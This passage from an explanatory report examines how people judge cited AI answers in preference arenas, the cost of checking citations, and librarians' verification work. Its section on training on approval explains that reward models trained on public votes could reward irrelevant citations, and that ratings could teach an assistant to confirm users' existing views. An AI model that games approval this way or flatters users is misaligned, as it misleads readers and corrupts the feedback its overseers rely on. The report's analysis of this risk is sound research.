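Two websites let people compare a pair of anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from the general public on answers that used web search. *SciArena* (2025) reports 20,832 votes on scientific questions from 102 researchers, who had each published at least two papers and attended an hour's training.

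Both teams estimated how an answer's features related to its chance of winning. A positive coefficient means people tended to prefer answers with more of that feature, and zero means no relation.

| Feature of the answer | General public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| More citations that don't | 0.273 | −0.154 |
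| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

If two answers are otherwise equal and differ by d, the chance that the higher-scoring one wins is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

With the public's coefficients, an answer one unit ahead on irrelevant citations wins 57 percent of the time, the same as one that leads by a unit on supporting citations. Among the researchers, unsupportive citations lower the chance of winning to 46 percent.

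These are correlations, and they rely on language models to classify which citations supported the claims. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that the public liked. But the researchers clearly reacted differently, perhaps because they knew the subject, or because the training and the task made them think about sources.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the researchers' votes and separated the effect of the number of citations from that of their variety. A typical increase in variety (one standard deviation) raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while a typical increase in number lowered it by 3.5. Researchers apparently preferred an answer that cites six papers once each to one that cites the same paper six times.

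### Making checking cheaper

Readers would probably check more citations if it took less time. Suppose a report has 40 citations, 10 of which don't support their claims, and it takes three minutes to open a source and find the relevant passage. The invented figures below show how much the design could matter.

| What the reader does | Time | Bad citations found |
|---|---|---|
| Opens all 40 sources | 120 minutes | 10 |
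| Opens four at random | 12 minutes | About 1 |
| Opens all 40 through links to the exact passage, at one minute each | 40 minutes | 10 |
| Reads a quoted passage beside each claim, at 30 seconds each | 20 minutes | Up to 10 |
| Opens only the 11 that a checking program flags | 33 minutes | 8 |

Quoted passages seem to offer the most benefit for the effort, but a quotation can leave out a condition that changes its meaning. A link to the exact place in the source avoids this problem if the link is correct. In the weather-article tests described earlier, two coding agents nearly always gave the correct page number for a quotation, while NotebookLM often named the wrong page.

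The last row assumes that a second model, which only checks citations, flags eight of the ten bad ones and three of the thirty good ones. The reader saves a lot of time but misses two errors, and may trust the unflagged claims more than they deserve.

Where a program displays the evidence also matters. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, students hovered over references more often than they clicked on them. Seven of the nine assistants already showed a preview on hover, so the preview would be a good place for the quoted passage. Displaying evidence is harder on phones. Chapekis and colleagues note that an AI Overview on a phone may display no sources until the user taps "Show more".

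None of these experiments counted the errors readers caught. The closest evidence on a checking design comes from Li and Aral, who highlighted some of the AI answers in colour. Green marked statements with a valid reference, and orange marked claims that other web pages contradicted. Highlighting lowered trust in the answer even when some of it was green. People who saw highlights also clicked less and spent less time on the answer than people who saw it plain.

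That is discouraging, but the highlighted answers had no references, so readers who noticed a claim marked in orange had no source to open. Li and Aral also cite earlier studies in which highlighting helped programmers find faulty AI-written code and alerted shoppers to misleading product information. An error would have spoiled what those people were trying to do, whereas someone reading about inflation for a survey can trust the answer a little less and move on.

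### Why satisfaction says little about accuracy

People ask a librarian a question because they don't know the answer, so they often can't judge whether the answer they get is right. They can judge whether the librarian was friendly, quick and attentive.

Suppose users are satisfied with 90 percent of correct answers and 80 percent of wrong ones. If a desk answers 55 percent of questions correctly, the share of satisfied users is

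0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.80 = 85.5 percent.

If training raises accuracy to 75 percent, satisfaction rises only to 87.5 percent. If the desk staff instead become so charming that users like wrong answers as much as right ones, satisfaction reaches 90 percent with no gain in accuracy. A manager who looked only at the satisfaction survey would therefore choose charm over training.

The students who used nine assistants show the same pattern. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for assistants with poor references. Qwen's references averaged 2.27 out of 4 for accuracy, the lowest of the nine.

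Satisfaction is still worth measuring. Ratings reflect rudeness, confusion and long waits, and a person who dislikes a service may not come back when an answer turns out to be wrong. Ratings are also more informative when mistakes are easy to discover, such as wrong opening hours. A library could ask people again a week later, after they have used the information, although fewer would reply.

### Training on approval

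People's approval can also influence an AI assistant's future answers. Developers can use votes to train a reward model, as OpenAI did for WebGPT, but the votes record only which answer people preferred, not why.

If developers trained a reward model on votes like those in *Search Arena*, it would probably score irrelevant citations almost as highly as supporting ones. Training an assistant with that reward model would do little to discourage irrelevant citations, and might encourage them because they are easier to produce. Votes from researchers, like those in *SciArena*, would discourage irrelevant citations. The choice of raters could therefore matter a great deal, though neither project tested this by training an assistant on its votes.

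Ratings may also reward agreement. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers to political questions about 0.3 points more than other answers. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that people phrased these questions to fit what they already believed. If they are right, an assistant trained on such ratings would learn to confirm people's views.

Replacing human raters with models doesn't solve the problem. Hou and colleagues gave four open models the pairs of answers that the researchers had judged, but not the cited sources, which the models had no way to look up. A typical increase in the variety of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points when the models judged, compared with 1.8 when the researchers did.

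In *SciArena*'s test of model judges, the best model picked the researchers' preferred answer 65.1 percent of the time. On a separate sample, a second researcher agreed with the first in 82 percent of cases. Developers who want approval to reflect accuracy need raters to look at the evidence, as GopherCite's raters did when they compared each answer with the quotation shown beside it.

### When library staff do the checking

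Librarians end up doing some of the checking that readers skip. Someone brings in a list of references from a chatbot and asks where to find them. The chatbot can invent a reference in seconds, but the librarian may have to search several catalogues before concluding that it doesn't exist.

Jinio and Lastimosa call this work "verification and repair" in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, a study in the repository of the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions. They started discussion threads on Reddit in April 2026 and analysed 19 comments from library workers in academic, public, science and archival settings. The other themes in the comments were changes to workflow, trust in librarians as mediators, and selective use of AI by library staff.

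The paper concludes that AI is shifting librarians' work towards correcting plausible mistakes, not replacing librarians. Its nineteen comments can show that some librarians spend time on such corrections, but not how often or how many hours. People with a story about fake references were also more likely to reply. A library could get much better evidence by having staff record for a month how long they spend on references that came from AI.

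Medical librarians have tried to move the checking back to the person who uses the AI. In an October 2026 editorial in the *Journal of the Medical Library Association*, Carroll, Boruff and Kraft (2026), in *AI, libraries, and literacy*, propose three tests for researchers who are considering using AI for a task:

- Compliance: do the ethics board and the journal allow it?
- Verifiability: can the researcher confirm that the output is valid?
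- Disclosure: is the researcher prepared to describe in detail how they used AI?

They give authors similar advice. They discourage asking AI to write an abstract from a draft paper, but accept asking it which words to cut to bring a 260-word abstract down to a 250-word limit. They also discourage having AI find citations and build an introduction around them. An author could instead write the introduction and ask AI whether each paragraph has a clear topic sentence.

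The editorial mainly warns about novices, who don't know enough to notice an error. Carroll and colleagues point out that experienced researchers are in much the same position outside their specialty. People also get used to trusting AI tools because the tools are usually right. This is an argument from experts and doesn't test the framework, but it fits the low rates of checking in the experiments.

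The verifiability principle also includes a stricter rule against using AI for any task you can't do yourself. That is reasonable for someone writing a research paper, who is responsible for all of it. But it would rule out most of what people want from a reference service, because they come for help with searches they can't do alone.

Checking a result is often easier than producing it. The school nurse may not know how to search a medical database, but can open a study and compare it with what the assistant wrote. The nurse would still need a librarian to run a separate search for any larger study the assistant missed.
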